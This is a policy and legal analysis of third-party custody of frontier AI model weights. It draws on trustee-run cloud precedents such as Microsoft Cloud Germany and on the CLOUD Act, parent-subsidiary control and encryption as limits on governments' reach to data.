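# Third-party custody of frontier AI model weights: lessons from trustee-run and ring-fenced clouds

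## Model weights, custodians and the reach of foreign law

Third-party custody of model weights means that someone other than the AI developer holds, guards or shares control over the developer's trained model. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them and enough chips can run the model. Most proposals for custody concern frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. A weak form of custody already exists, because developers that rent data centres keep their weights on another company's machines. Stronger forms would give the custodian some power to refuse the developer, a government, or both.

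The closest precedent for third-party custody of model weights comes from cloud computing. Since 2015, several cloud companies have tried to put customers' data beyond the reach of foreign governments by giving control over it to a trustee, a local operator or a separate subsidiary. A ring-fenced cloud is separated from the rest of its provider's global network by location, staff, ownership or encryption keys. The designers of these clouds faced the question of whose orders the custodian must obey, as would any custodian of model weights.

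### The file and the chips

A language model converts text into numbers, combines them with its weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and converts the result into a probability for each possible next piece of text. The program that does this is fairly short, and much of its design is public. The weights are the expensive part, because a developer starts from random values and adjusts them over trillions of words of text, using thousands of chips for weeks or months.

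Training produces a file. A model with one trillion weights, at one byte each, takes up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive and can be sent over a one-gigabit connection in a little over two hours. A thief who copies the file gets the result of the training without paying for it or needing to understand it. The owner still has the original, so may not notice the theft. Nobody can recall the copy, and making more costs almost nothing, so one successful theft in a hundred attempts is enough for the developer to lose control of the model. The thief also escapes every safeguard the developer keeps outside the file, such as request filters, usage logs and the power to close an account, and can train the model further to weaken its refusals.

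To run the model, though, an operator also needs compute, meaning specialised chips and the data centres that house them. The chips must hold the weights in memory and perform roughly two arithmetic operations per weight in use for each word or part of a word that the model produces. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the trillion-weight model would need eight of them, the number in one standard server. A small company or a criminal group could get hold of one. Serving millions of people, or running thousands of copies at once on research or cyber operations, takes whole data centres, which few organisations own and which are hard to hide. Someone who stole the weights could therefore do some kinds of harm with a single server, but would need many more chips for others.

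### The powers a custodian might hold

A custodian is a party that holds or guards an asset for others under stated rules. For a model, that description covers very different jobs, because control over the weights divides into at least seven powers:

- *Store*: keep a copy, perhaps in encrypted form.
- *Read*: see the numbers themselves, which takes the decryption key or access to the memory of a machine that is running the model.
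- *Run*: give the model inputs and receive its outputs.
- *Copy*: make another usable file somewhere else.
- *Update*: change the weights by further training, or replace them with a newer version.
- *Release*: hand the weights to someone else, or publish them.
- *Stop*: end the model's operation by cutting power, withholding a key or deleting copies.

Some powers over model weights are hard to separate. Anyone who can read the weights can usually copy them, and anyone with a usable copy can release it. Other powers are easier to grant on their own. A vault company holding an encrypted drive can only store the weights, and an AI company's ordinary customers run its models every day without access to the weights. Whether a custodian can stop a model depends on how many copies exist. A custodian with the only running copy can stop it, but deleting a backup leaves other copies running. The right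 to updates is often overlooked, but developers replace their best models within months, so a custodian without that right soon holds a model of little practical value.

Cloud companies have already divided control this way. In 2015, Microsoft announced a German cloud in which a separate custodian, called a data trustee, would have sole control over access to customer data.

### Three kinds of demand

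The two governments that matter most to any such arrangement are those of the home state, whose law governs the company that owns the technology or the weights, and the host state, where the machines are located. Each has some legal reach, meaning power to compel someone to disclose, hand over, alter or switch off something.

A government may order someone to disclose a copy of data while the holder keeps the original. For weights, this comes close to transferring the whole asset, because the copy works as well as the original, whereas for email the loss is one of privacy. A government may instead seize the asset itself, by taking drives, servers, a building or the shares of the company that owns them. The host state is best placed to do this because its police can enter the premises. Or a government may force the withdrawal of a service by ordering a company to stop supplying software updates,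 engineers, licences or new chips. Home states can use sanctions and export controls to do this.

Protection against one of these demands may be useless against another. If only the customer has the encryption keys, a provider ordered to disclose data can hand over only unreadable files, but the home state can still order it to shut the service down. A locally owned data centre with its own staff may keep running for a while after such an order, but the host state can seize all of it. A second copy of the weights abroad would survive a shutdown at home, but it would also be another copy that could be seized. Legal disputes over clouds have mostly concerned disclosure, so they are only a partial guide for weights.

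### Emails in Dublin

The leading dispute began in 2013, when US federal agents investigating drug trafficking obtained a warrant for a Microsoft customer's email account. Microsoft found that the contents of the emails were stored in its Dublin data centre and asked the court to quash the part of the warrant that covered them. The court refused and held the company in civil contempt, according to Justia's summary of *United States v. Microsoft Corp* (2018).

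The servers were in Ireland, so the U.S. government would ordinarily have asked Ireland for help through a mutual legal assistance treaty. But Microsoft was an American company, and American courts had jurisdiction over it. The government later took this argument to the Supreme Court. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* asked whether a provider must make disclosure "in the United States" of emails under its control "even if the provider has decided to store that material abroad". On this framing, the legally important act is the disclosure, which takes place in the United States, and storing the emails abroad is the company's business decision.

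In July 2016 the federal appeals court in New York, the Second Circuit, ruled for Microsoft, holding that the Stored Communications Act, the 1986 statute behind the warrant, did not authorise the government to demand data stored abroad. Four members of the court dissented when it declined to rehear the case. In 2017 a federal court in Pennsylvania ordered Google to comply with similar warrants, reasoning that any invasion of privacy would happen in the United States, when the data was disclosed. Schwartz (2018), in *Legal Access to the Global Cloud*, argues that both courts misunderstood the technology. Some clouds split files into pieces and constantly move the pieces among data centres in several countries, so a file has no stable location. Others keep a customer's data in a chosen country. In a third design, a foreign trustee manages the data, and encryption and trust law bring it under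 the trustee's legal system. Schwartz expected foreign customers to use such designs to avoid American rules.

The Supreme Court never decided the question because Congress changed the law while the case was pending. The Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data Act (CLOUD Act), which became law on 23 March 2018, lets US authorities compel providers under US jurisdiction to disclose data they control, wherever it is stored. The government obtained a new warrant under the Act, and both sides agreed that it had replaced the old one. In April, the Court declared the case moot and vacated the appeal judgment (U.S. Supreme Court, 2018).

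### The CLOUD Act's test

Section 2713 of title 18 of the U.S. Code applies to providers of electronic communication services, which let users send and receive messages, and providers of remote computing services, which offer the public computer storage or processing over a network. These providers must preserve, back up or disclose the contents of communications, and any record or other information pertaining to a customer or subscriber, when these are within their "possession, custody, or control". The duty applies whether the data is inside or outside the United States.

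A company must also be subject to US jurisdiction before the duty binds it. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) maintains that the Act brought no new parties under US jurisdiction and merely restored the accepted reading of the older statute. *Demystifying the debate on the US CLOUD Act vs European/UK Data Sovereignty*, by the law firm CMS, describes the Act as extending that statute to data overseas. A custodian faces the same rule either way. How far "control" extends through foreign subsidiaries and partners matters much more, and lawyers disagree about it.

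Section 2713 is poorly suited to obtaining weights that a developer keeps on its own servers, because they are not a customer's communication or record. But if a European developer rents storage from an American cloud company, it becomes a customer, and the disclosure rules on GovInfo extend to content that a provider holds on a customer's behalf for storage or processing. On a plain reading, a file of weights could qualify, although a court might disagree. Prosecutors would still need a criminal investigation to which the file was relevant and, for a warrant, probable cause to believe that it contained evidence of a crime, so a government that simply wanted the model would have to rely on other law.

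According to CMS, a provider can ask a court to quash or modify an order under the Act if the target is neither a US person nor a US resident, compliance risks breaking foreign law, and the foreign country has a data-sharing agreement with the United States. Britain has had such an agreement in force since October 2022. The European Union has none, so providers there have to rely on older doctrines of comity, or respect between legal systems. The firm believes no cloud company has yet had to test these doctrines in court. The Act gives the government no new power to make a provider decrypt data.

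Actual disclosures look rare. In the second half of 2024, Microsoft received 173 law-enforcement requests worldwide for enterprise cloud customers' data. It gave US authorities content belonging to five non-American enterprise customers whose data was stored outside the United States, none of them in the EU or the European Free Trade Association. Amazon reports no such disclosure of enterprise or government cloud content since it began counting in 2020. These figures are reassuring for a bank with payroll records abroad, but they are weaker evidence about frontier weights, which a government might want far more than it has wanted any company's email.

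Other countries claim similar reach. In September 2025 an Ontario court ordered the French cloud company OVHcloud, through its Canadian subsidiary, to produce account data from servers in France, Britain and Australia. OVHcloud had objected that the subsidiary had no access to the data and that disclosure would breach French law, and it has since applied for judicial review. The case suggests that a custodian with a branch in another country may be subject to that country's courts, even if its owners are elsewhere.

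### Intelligence orders and the European block

Criminal warrants are only one route to disclosure. Section 702 of the US Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), enacted in 2008, let intelligence agencies require American communications providers to help collect the communications of non-Americans abroad without an individual court order for each target. Instead, a special court approved general procedures for up to a year at a time. The section lapsed on 12 June 2026, but the Congressional Research Service explains in *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) that existing orders and directives stay in force until they expire. According to the Brennan Center, an advocacy group, the court approved the latest set on 17 March 2026, so collection can continue until March 2027. Sledge (2026) reports in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump's Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*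 that leading Democrats on the intelligence committees were pressing for renewal before the new Congress sits. On 18 November it was still unsettled whether the annual defence bill would include a renewal, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

If Congress does nothing, agencies will generally need an individual order for each target, based on probable cause to believe that the target is a foreign power or its agent. That would give a private person in Lyon meaningful new protection. It would help a custodian run by a foreign government less, because a foreign government is a foreign power by definition.

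Under Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a foreign court judgment or administrative decision ordering a company to transfer or disclose personal data is enforceable only if it rests on an international agreement, such as a mutual legal assistance treaty. The company may still transfer the data if another ground in the regulation allows it. An unlawful transfer can bring a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of the company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider with an American parent and European customers can therefore face a penalty in Europe for obeying an American order and one in the United States for refusing it. Article 48 may not protect model weights, because it covers only personal data and it is disputed whether weights count as personal data.

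### Theft and the owner

Custody of weights might serve two purposes, which proposals do not always distinguish. The first is to protect the weights from theft by criminals, foreign intelligence services or the developer's own staff. The second is to provide some assurance that the developer, or its home state acting through it, cannot use the model for whatever it likes, release it recklessly, or cut off a country that has come to depend on it.

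Model weights are easiest to protect from theft when there are few copies, few people have access, and the machines holding them have as little connection to the outside world as possible. The best custodian for this purpose may well be the developer itself, or a contractor that works under its orders. A check on the owner, however, requires a party that the owner cannot dismiss or command, with enough access to know which model is running and enough power to refuse an update or stop the machines. To guard against access to the model being cut off, that party also needs a working copy and its own chips.

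Every addition of that kind gives a thief another target. A government that accepts a readable copy of a frontier model as insurance against the developer has to guard that copy as closely as the developer guards the original, against the same attackers and probably with less practice. The opposite failure, securing the weights without limiting the developer's control, is easier to overlook. A developer could move its weights into a military-grade vault, admit only four people and satisfy every security auditor, and still keep all the powers to run, update, release and stop the model.

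## The case for an independent trustee: Microsoft Cloud Germany

Supporters of an independent trustee argue that a company can protect files from its home government by giving up its own access to them. An order to the company then achieves little, because the company cannot open the files. Anyone who wants them has to go to the trustee, which answers to another country's courts. Microsoft Cloud Germany put this idea into practice from 2016, and no other company offered anything like it when Schwartz wrote about it in 2018.

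### Why Microsoft gave up access

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, who had worked for the US National Security Agency, began to reveal how the agency collected data with the secret help of American technology companies. Many foreign customers then looked for clouds that avoided US territory, and the research firm Forrester estimated that this could cost American businesses up to $180 billion. In October 2015 the EU's highest court struck down Safe Harbor, the agreement that governed transfers of personal data to the United States. Darrow (2015), reporting on Microsoft's German plans a few weeks later, linked them to this growing concern about privacy. Microsoft was also still appealing against the Dublin warrant.

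In its launch announcement, Microsoft (2015) cited a survey by the industry association Bitkom in which 83% of German companies expected their cloud provider to run data centres in Germany. This is weaker support for the trustee scheme than it looks, because a provider can run a local data centre without a trustee, and customers who wanted only the location had no reason to pay for one.

### How the scheme divided control

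The German cloud offered three Microsoft services: Azure, which rents out computing power and storage; Office 365, which includes email and documents; and Dynamics CRM Online, which keeps records of a company's dealings with its customers. The data centers in Frankfurt and Magdeburg exchanged data for backup, so no copy had to be kept abroad in case one site failed. Deutsche Telekom supplied the network that joined them (Deutsche Telekom, 2015).

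Microsoft's *Welcome to Azure Germany* describes the German cloud as a physically isolated instance of Azure. Both its network and its management systems were separate from the rest of Azure, according to the blog post *Azure Germany Learning* (2019). Cloud companies normally run their data centres from shared systems that let engineers in one country repair servers in another. Without those shared systems, an engineer at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington, could not simply log in to a server in Magdeburg.

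The trustee was T-Systems International, Deutsche Telekom's arm for corporate customers. In a December post for German customers, Microsoft (2015) explained that T-Systems came under German law because it was an independent company headquartered in Germany. T-Systems controlled entry to the buildings, as well as the accounts and role-based permissions that gave access to customer data. A Microsoft blog post called these controls the physical and logical keys. T-Systems also managed the data centres and their network, and handled incidents.

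Schwartz adds that the cloud encrypted customer data and that only T-Systems held the keys, so Microsoft could not read the data even if it obtained the files. The two Microsoft documents he cites are less specific. One says that T-Systems controls physical and logical access, and the other, a general page about Microsoft's business clouds, says that reading encrypted data requires a decryption key. In any cloud of this kind, a mail server also has to work with readable text to search messages or filter spam, so at those moments control over the server, rather than encryption, protects the data.

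Microsoft still had to maintain its products. To get access, it had to submit a request with a reason, and it could do so only for a limited list of purposes, such as network maintenance. Once the request had passed a check, T-Systems could open one particular service to the engineer until the task was finished, and it supervised the work.

Each customer signed the usual agreement with Microsoft and an amendment that made T-Systems the data trustee. The customer therefore had a direct claim on T-Systems if T-Systems improperly gave Microsoft access, and did not have to rely on Microsoft to enforce the rules against itself. In a separate contract with T-Systems, Microsoft promised to stay out unless T-Systems or the customer gave permission.

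T-Systems therefore had an effective veto over whether Microsoft could read or copy customer data, but Microsoft could still update the software or stop offering the service.

### An American warrant for a German mailbox

Suppose that in the summer of 2018, FBI agents investigating bribery want the mailbox of a sales manager at an engineering company in Stuttgart. A few months earlier, the CLOUD Act had extended American warrants to data held abroad. A Justice Department policy of December 2017 advised prosecutors to ask a business for its own data before approaching its cloud provider, unless this would compromise the investigation. The agents suspect the company's directors too, so they instead obtain a warrant from an American judge and serve it on Microsoft in Redmond.

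Microsoft replies that the emails are not in its possession, custody or control. It had told customers, in a compliance paper on the German cloud that Schwartz quotes, that it would be "unable to comply" with government requests for their data. The prosecutors object that Microsoft built the system and that its engineers regularly access it to make repairs. Microsoft answers that the engineers have access only when T-Systems allows it, and only for purposes listed in the contract, which do not include answering a foreign warrant.

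If the judge accepts this, the agents have to turn to T-Systems. Cherry (2015), in *Data Trustees May Address Customers' Privacy Concerns*, noted at the launch that the trustee would handle governments' legal requests for data. T-Systems could argue that an American court has no authority over it, or that German law forbids the disclosure. The first argument has a weakness. Its parent, Deutsche Telekom, did business in more than 50 countries and was the majority owner of T-Mobile US, so an American court could have put pressure on the group by threatening its American business. On the second argument, the court would weigh American interests in the evidence against German interests in privacy.

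The agents' remaining option is to ask Germany for the mailbox under the two countries' treaty on legal assistance. German authorities would judge the request under German criminal procedure and, if it met the standard, could order T-Systems to produce the mailbox, which T-Systems would then have to do. Schwartz cites an estimate that such requests take ten months on average.

Governments could still obtain a mailbox under the scheme, but the decision moved from an American judge to German authorities and the process became slower. This change helped customers who distrusted American surveillance and trusted German courts, though not those who feared the German state.

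### Schwartz's argument

Schwartz gives the fullest legal defence of the trustee design. He argues that the answer to a demand for data should depend on who can access the data and from where. He defines three models from the standpoint of a company headquartered in the United States.

A *Data Shard* cloud scatters pieces of files across countries, as Google's did in the Pennsylvania case. Only a legal team in the United States could retrieve the pieces for the authorities.

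A *Data Localization* cloud keeps data in one country or region. In the complete version, staff can open the data only from within that region. Microsoft's Dublin data centre was a partial version, because employees in Redmond could retrieve the emails stored there.

A *Data Trust* cloud can also be local, but it splits the provider's job in two. A data manager looks after the hardware and software, while only a data trustee can access the data. This split, which Schwartz calls "divisibility of control", matters because disclosure law is generally based on the assumption that whoever runs the machines can produce the data on them.

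His predictions for the main legal routes were as follows.

| Legal route | Data Shard | Data Localization | Data Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warrant under the Stored Communications Act | Applies. The provider can object that foreign law forbids disclosure, but its American ties weaken the objection | Applies. The objection is stronger if staff can open the data only from abroad | The provider can deny having possession, custody or control and refer the request to the trustee |
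| Subpoena | Courts treat it as a domestic matter | Unsettled | The provider has a strong defence, and the trustee can argue that it is only a caretaker |
| Foreign surveillance law | Applies as it does to any American provider | Probably applies if staff can open the data from the United States | Unlikely to compel cooperation, though agencies may try to break in |
| Treaty request | Irrelevant, because the search is domestic | Goes to the country that has the data | Goes to the trustee, under the law of its country |

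On warrants, Schwartz argues that Microsoft might possess the encrypted data on the German servers without possessing the information it represents. Microsoft had also promised in a binding contract not to seek that information. He concludes that a provider in this position would "likely be on solid ground" in referring a warrant to the trustee. An American court would then have to treat the trustee much as it would treat a foreign company running a purely foreign cloud.

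Subpoenas worried Schwartz more, because the government can issue them without a judge and he expected it to use them more often. In the *Bank of Nova Scotia* case, a federal appeals court upheld an order requiring a Canadian bank with American branches to produce records from the Bahamas, even though disclosure would break Bahamian law. No court had applied that ruling to data that a cloud provider stores for others. To decide whether a company controls a document, courts have often asked whether the company has the "practical ability" to obtain it, and Schwartz thought Microsoft could show that it had none.

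T-Systems did have that ability, so it needed a different defence. Schwartz compared it to a company that rents out storage lockers. A bank creates its own records of a customer's payments, in a format it chooses, whereas a trustee only looks after what the customer puts in and may not be able to read it. He acknowledged a plausible reply based on the third-party doctrine in American constitutional law, under which people who voluntarily hand information to someone else generally lose their reasonable expectation of privacy in it. The Supreme Court had applied the doctrine to telephone records as well as bank records.

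Schwartz thought it unlikely that American intelligence agencies could use foreign surveillance law, including Section 702, to compel help from a trustee cloud, because neither the provider nor the trustee opened communications in the United States and both counted as non-American companies. The second reason is doubtful in this case. T-Systems was not American, and perhaps Microsoft's German subsidiary wasn't either, but Microsoft itself is American and wrote the software. Schwartz also pointed out that a 1981 executive order gives the agencies broad authority to collect data abroad without anyone's cooperation. How well a trustee can protect data from that kind of collection depends on its security.

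Schwartz cautioned that protection against warrants depends heavily on how courts read "possession, custody, or control", and that any later comity analysis depends on the facts of each case. He accepted that a court might order disclosure from any of the three kinds of cloud if timely access bore on "a matter of great significance". An ordinary mailbox would rarely meet that standard. His argument is weakest for frontier model weights, the case that matters most for AI, because a government seeking them would almost certainly claim that they met it.

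Schwartz discloses that Microsoft, his university's law and technology centre and the Fritz Thyssen Foundation supported his research. Readers can check his legal reasoning against the cases he cites, but his account of who could do what inside the data centres deserves more caution because it draws mostly on Microsoft's datasheet and compliance paper.

### The software came from Microsoft

A trustee that runs someone else's software has to trust the people who write it. In *Microsoft and Telekom no longer offer cloud storage under German jurisdiction*, Nextcloud, which sells a competing product, praises the scheme as a clever way around the legal problem. But it also raises the possibility that a foreign government could compel Microsoft to build a back door into the software.

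Suppose an update to the mail program made an extra copy of one customer's messages whenever someone opened them. Encrypting the stored files would not help, because the program handles readable text at that point. A T-Systems supervisor could watch a Microsoft engineer install the update and notice nothing wrong. The supervision promised in the launch announcements applied to access, not code, and no supervisor could read all of Azure or Office 365 before each release. Refusing all updates would have been worse, because criminals exploit old, unrepaired flaws.

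The best reply is that copied data still has to leave the network. T-Systems managed that network, so an altered program could not connect directly to Microsoft without creating traffic that T-Systems might notice and block. This would stop a crude attempt, but a more careful one could hide the copied data in ordinary traffic, such as outgoing email.

There is also the legal reply that an order to sabotage a product goes much further than a warrant for stored email, which requires a company to hand over something it has. It is unclear how far American courts would go. In 2016 the US government tried to make Apple write software that would help unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple resisted, and the government dropped the case after finding another way in, so no appeals court settled the question.

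Together, these replies seem good enough for ordinary criminal investigations. A prosecutor who could once have sent Microsoft a routine form would instead need a covert technical operation with a doubtful legal basis, and would risk a scandal that damaged one of America's largest exporters. An intelligence agency with a more important target might accept those risks.

The problem would be harder for a trustee guarding model weights. It too would run the developer's software, but it would also receive each new version of the model as a file of numbers. The trustee could confirm that the file was the one the developer had sent, but since it could not work out everything the new model would do by reading the numbers, it would have to test the model or take the developer's word.

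### How it ended

Azure opened in the German trustee cloud in September 2016 (eWeek, *Microsoft Cloud Germany Opens Using Data Trustee Model*, 2016). In March 2018, Microsoft (2018) announced plans for more German data centres, which would store customers' data in Germany but belong to its global network. *Microsoft to Control Future Data Centers in Germany* (Cherry, 2018) noted that Deutsche Telekom would not be their trustee. From August 2018, Microsoft accepted no new customers in the trustee cloud and added no features or services. On 30 September 2020, it announced that the trustee cloud would close on 29 October 2021. Microsoft kept it running for roughly three years after closing it to new customers so that existing customers could move.

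MSPoweruser's *Microsoft is discontinuing the German data trustee model* quotes Microsoft's explanation that customers' needs had shifted and that the isolation of the German cloud limited "the flexibility and consistency customers desire today". According to Microsoft's documentation, some services in global Azure were missing from the German version and others needed different settings, so developers had to check and adapt programs written for the global cloud. Microsoft promised that the new regions would offer full connection to the global cloud and "market competitive pricing". When they opened, it named Deutsche Telekom, the former trustee, as a partner that would help bring in customers.

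Press accounts were harsher. According to Nextcloud's summary of an article in Handelsblatt, a German business newspaper, the trustee cloud cost 25% more than ordinary cloud computing. Companies had delays and crashes when they tried to connect it securely to subsidiaries in Asia or databases overseas. Servers failed regularly, and system updates were often impossible.

The claim that Microsoft lost more than €100 million on the project comes from the same article. Handelsblatt attributed the figure to its own sources, and Nextcloud, which repeated it, had an interest in making the project look bad. A similar figure from earlier in 2018, which Young (2018) cites from Handelsblatt and another German publication in *Is Microsoft opening data centres in Germany?*, is a separate planned investment of more than €100 million in the new data centres. The loss is plausible for a separate cloud with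 few customers, but the evidence for the exact amount is weak.

Nextcloud also suggested that the CLOUD Act had reduced the pressure on Microsoft to protect privacy, or had even created pressure not to. The timing is some evidence against this, since Microsoft announced the new German data centres on 14 March 2018, nine days before the Act became law, although the bill was already before Congress. A simpler explanation is that most customers had wanted their data in Germany, and once Microsoft could offer that more cheaply and with more features, few had reason to pay extra for a trustee.

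Schwartz cites no actual order against the German cloud, and his predictions about it are hypothetical. No public ruling on the scheme seems to exist, and it apparently failed commercially before any court tested it. A court may still have tested it out of public view, because American courts often seal warrants and intelligence orders are secret. If prosecutors never sought an order, they may have expected to lose, in which case the scheme made customers safer, or they may not have been pursuing any of its few customers.

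The closure exposed a gap in the design. T-Systems could keep Microsoft away from the data, but it could not keep the service running once Microsoft decided to end it. Customers had three years to leave because Microsoft chose an orderly closure. If the US government had ordered Microsoft to withdraw its engineers and updates, they might have had much less time, and the trustee's control over access would not have helped them.

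The commercial failure is a weaker argument against trustees for model weights. Customers of the German cloud could choose a cheaper product, but a government could legally require custody for running a frontier model, and a 25% surcharge might then be tolerable. The operational burden would be harder to accept. Microsoft could give up access to its customers' emails because its business did not depend on reading them, whereas an AI developer's staff need to run, test and retrain its weights every day. If a trustee had to approve and supervise each of those tasks, it would delay the developer's own research, much as it delayed the German cloud's customers.

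## The case that legal reach follows the company

Lawyers who take the opposing view ask whether someone within a court's power can obtain the data. A judge in New York can order a company there to produce what its Frankfurt business holds, and fine it for every day it refuses, even though she cannot send officers into a data centre in Frankfurt. On this view, local servers, local engineers and a locally registered company help only if they stop everyone within the court's power from obtaining the data.

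Suppose an American cloud company sets up a German subsidiary with German staff, and an American court orders the parent to disclose a customer's files. The parent can tell the subsidiary's managers to send them and, as owner, can replace managers who refuse. The managers may object that the transfer would break European privacy law, but even if they are right, the parent still faces the American court's order. Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud, which opened in January 2026, has this structure. According to the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), the record of a French parliamentary hearing, Amazon's representative testified that only European staff run its daily operations and that it could keep working if Europe were cut off from the rest of the world. But Amazon owns it, whereas Microsoft did not own the company that served as its German trustee, which is why Schwartz predicted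 that Microsoft could deny having control.

### Parents and subsidiaries

In March 2025, legal scholars at the University of Cologne wrote an opinion for Germany's interior ministry on American access to cloud data. It became public through a freedom-of-information request, as heise online's *US Authorities Have Far-Reaching Access to European Cloud Data* reported. The ministry had asked whether American authorities could still obtain data if an American company founded a subsidiary under German law and ran the cloud in Germany. The scholars answered that the authorities could, provided the parent company could make the subsidiary hand the data over.

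Those who argue that legal reach follows the company rely on two cases about a New York bank. In 1959 a federal appeals court held that if an officer has enough control over a branch's records to have them sent to head office for any business purpose, he can also have them sent there for the government. In 1968 the same court considered an American demand for the bank's records in Germany. It weighed the interests of both countries and the hardship to the bank, among other factors, and enforced the demand because German law threatened the bank only with civil liability, not punishment.

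The precedents fit cloud companies imperfectly. A branch is legally part of the bank, but a subsidiary is a separate company. The bank was also producing its own business records, not files it stored for customers. The scholars infer that a parent controls its subsidiaries as a bank controls its branches. That seems right for a wholly owned subsidiary, whose managers answer to the parent. It is less certain for a joint venture, because American courts disagree about what control means. Some require a legal right to the documents, while others accept the practical ability to get them. An American minority shareholder might have no legal right to a joint venture's data but still be able to obtain it through the engineers it supplies.

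The Cologne scholars also studied Section 702, the surveillance power that lapsed in June 2026. In 2022 a data centre for cloud services, whose name is still secret, persuaded the surveillance court that it was not a communications provider of the kind the section covered. Congress responded in 2024 by extending the section to almost any service provider with access to equipment that carries or stores communications. The scholars note that this could include hairdressers and dentists. If Congress revives the section with the same wording, a custodian that only houses other people's machines could receive an order, and the section would give it no right to object that compliance would break foreign law.

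### How a European company could stay outside the Act

European ownership does not settle the matter either. Ramos, Maciejewski and Jongen (2022), in *Application of the CLOUD Act to EU Entities*, advised the Dutch government's cybersecurity centre on how an organisation could avoid the Act completely. Their memorandum, written for the law firm Greenberg Traurig, recommends processing the data through a non-American company that meets one of two conditions:

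- It has no corporate ties to any company with a presence in the United States and too little American business of its own for a court there to claim jurisdiction. In particular, it does not sell to American customers.
- It has a related company in the United States, but that company has no possession, custody or control over the data in Europe.

The second condition would allow a French cloud company to keep an American sales office, provided the office could not open European customers' files. Neither condition allows an American parent company, because the lawyers assume that a parent always possesses or controls its subsidiary's data.

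Whether a foreign company does enough American business to be sued in the United States depends on the facts. Both the Dutch memorandum and the Cologne opinion discuss *Plixer v. Scrutinizer*, a 2018 case about a German software company that had no American office, took payment in euros and sent no staff to the United States. But its website was in English, it did nothing to turn American users away, and in about three years it had gained 156 American customers, who brought in just under $200,000. The First Circuit, a regional appeals court, held that the company could be sued in the United States, though it thought the question was close. The Cologne opinion mistakenly attributes the ruling to the Supreme Court, whose decisions are binding nationwide.

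*Plixer* is also limited, because this kind of jurisdiction covers only disputes connected with the company's American business. A European cloud company with a few customers in Ohio might have to answer an order about one of those customers' accounts, but an order for a Lyon hospital's files would be much harder to justify. A court can claim jurisdiction over everything a company does only if the company is essentially at home in the United States. In 2014 the Supreme Court held that Daimler's American subsidiary did not make the German parent at home in California.

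This limit would do little to protect a custodian of American model weights. A Swiss vault company whose only client was an American AI developer would fail the first condition because it would be selling to an American customer. An order for that developer's weights would also concern the same business that connected the vault to the United States.

A court must then enforce its order. Ramos and colleagues cite a case in which a foreign entity was fined $50,000 a day for ignoring a grand jury's subpoena, but they doubt a court could collect such a fine from a company with nothing in the United States. A large cloud company, however, would have American property and revenue at risk.

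### American staff

The Dutch cybersecurity centre also asked whether the US government could bypass a European company by ordering an American employee to hand over the company's data. The lawyers replied that in theory it could not, but that in practice it most likely could. A warrant under the Stored Communications Act requires jurisdiction over the company. But American courts can subpoena an American national living abroad and, if she ignores the subpoena, fine her up to $100,000 and seize her property in the United States.

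The subpoena covers information in her own possession, custody or control. Files saved on her laptop would probably count. Files she can only open remotely are less likely to count, although the government could argue that they do. The lawyers worry that she will not know the difference. If the order also forbids her to tell her employer, she may copy and send whatever she can reach. They therefore advise against giving American nationals access to relevant data.

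They add that officials can also just ask employees to cooperate, and cite research in which more than 90% of people agreed to intrusive searches of their own phones. That is weak evidence about how an engineer would respond if asked to betray her employer and perhaps break European law. The argument about subpoenas is stronger, and custodians that responded to it by banning American staff would exclude many of the people who know how to run a frontier model.

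The memorandum ends with a warning about suppliers. If a cloud company uses Cisco's routers and Cisco can access customers' data through them, an order to Cisco might obtain data that the cloud company's own structure protects. A check on a custodian therefore needs to cover its suppliers' access to data as well as its ownership.

### When the provider has no key

Suppose a provider stores files that only its customers can decrypt, and an American court orders it to disclose some of them. Ramos and colleagues think the government could have trouble showing that the files are in the provider's possession, custody or control. The CLOUD Act does not require providers to be able to decrypt data, and without the key a provider cannot tell whether it has what the warrant describes. They conclude that proper encryption "will prevent access to most data".

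This can be reconciled with their rule about American parent companies, although the two seem to conflict. A parent can get readable files through its subsidiary only if the subsidiary can open them. Otherwise, it gets unreadable files.

The scholars at the University of Cologne argue both sides. They agree that the Stored Communications Act neither requires nor forbids any kind of encryption. A provider may encrypt data in a way that it cannot undo, and it would then probably lack the control that the duty to disclose depends on. Investigators could still seize the servers and try to decrypt the files.

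But the scholars also note that American procedure requires the parties to a lawsuit to keep evidence they know may be relevant, and that courts can punish them for destroying it, sometimes even when the destruction was accidental. A provider that regularly receives disclosure orders might be expected to foresee more of them, and so might have to keep its customers' data available. Authorities can also require a provider to preserve particular data. The scholars reason that a provider that has locked itself out cannot meet these duties and risks large fines or criminal penalties. They conclude by doubting that a provider can escape disclosure this way. heise online reported this warning but left out their view that the provider would probably lack control.

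The argument about control is much stronger than the warning. The duty to keep evidence binds the parties to a case, and the decision the scholars cite for it came from a securities lawsuit. When prosecutors investigate a cloud provider's customer, the provider is usually not a party. A provider that never had a key also has not destroyed anything, and it can preserve the encrypted file for as long as a court requires. The scholars suggest that Section 2713 of the Stored Communications Act might itself contain a general duty to store data, though they leave the question open. The wording counts against that reading, because the section requires providers to comply with "the obligations of this chapter" to preserve, back up or disclose data. That phrase refers to duties elsewhere in the statute and does not obviously create a new one.

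The warning has more force if the provider gives up its access only after learning of an investigation. Deleting its keys at that point is much like shredding documents, and a court could punish the company even though nobody can now recover the data. The provider must also be unable to get the key back. If it can reset a customer's key through account recovery, or change the software to capture the key, a court that looks at practical ability may find that it still has control.

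A custodian that stores an encrypted backup of a model could have a good defence against an order to disclose readable weights, as long as someone else has held the key from the start. This defence would not normally help a developer or data centre that runs the model, because the chips need the weights in readable form.

### Sworn answers in Paris

On 10 June 2025, a French Senate inquiry into public procurement questioned Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs (Sénat, *Convocation*, 2025). A senator asked him whether he could guarantee under oath that French citizens' data would never go to American authorities without France's explicit agreement. "No, I cannot guarantee it," he replied, according to PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access*. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* quotes another of his answers, "If we are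 compelled, we provide the data". Carniaux also testified that no European company or public body had so far been affected.

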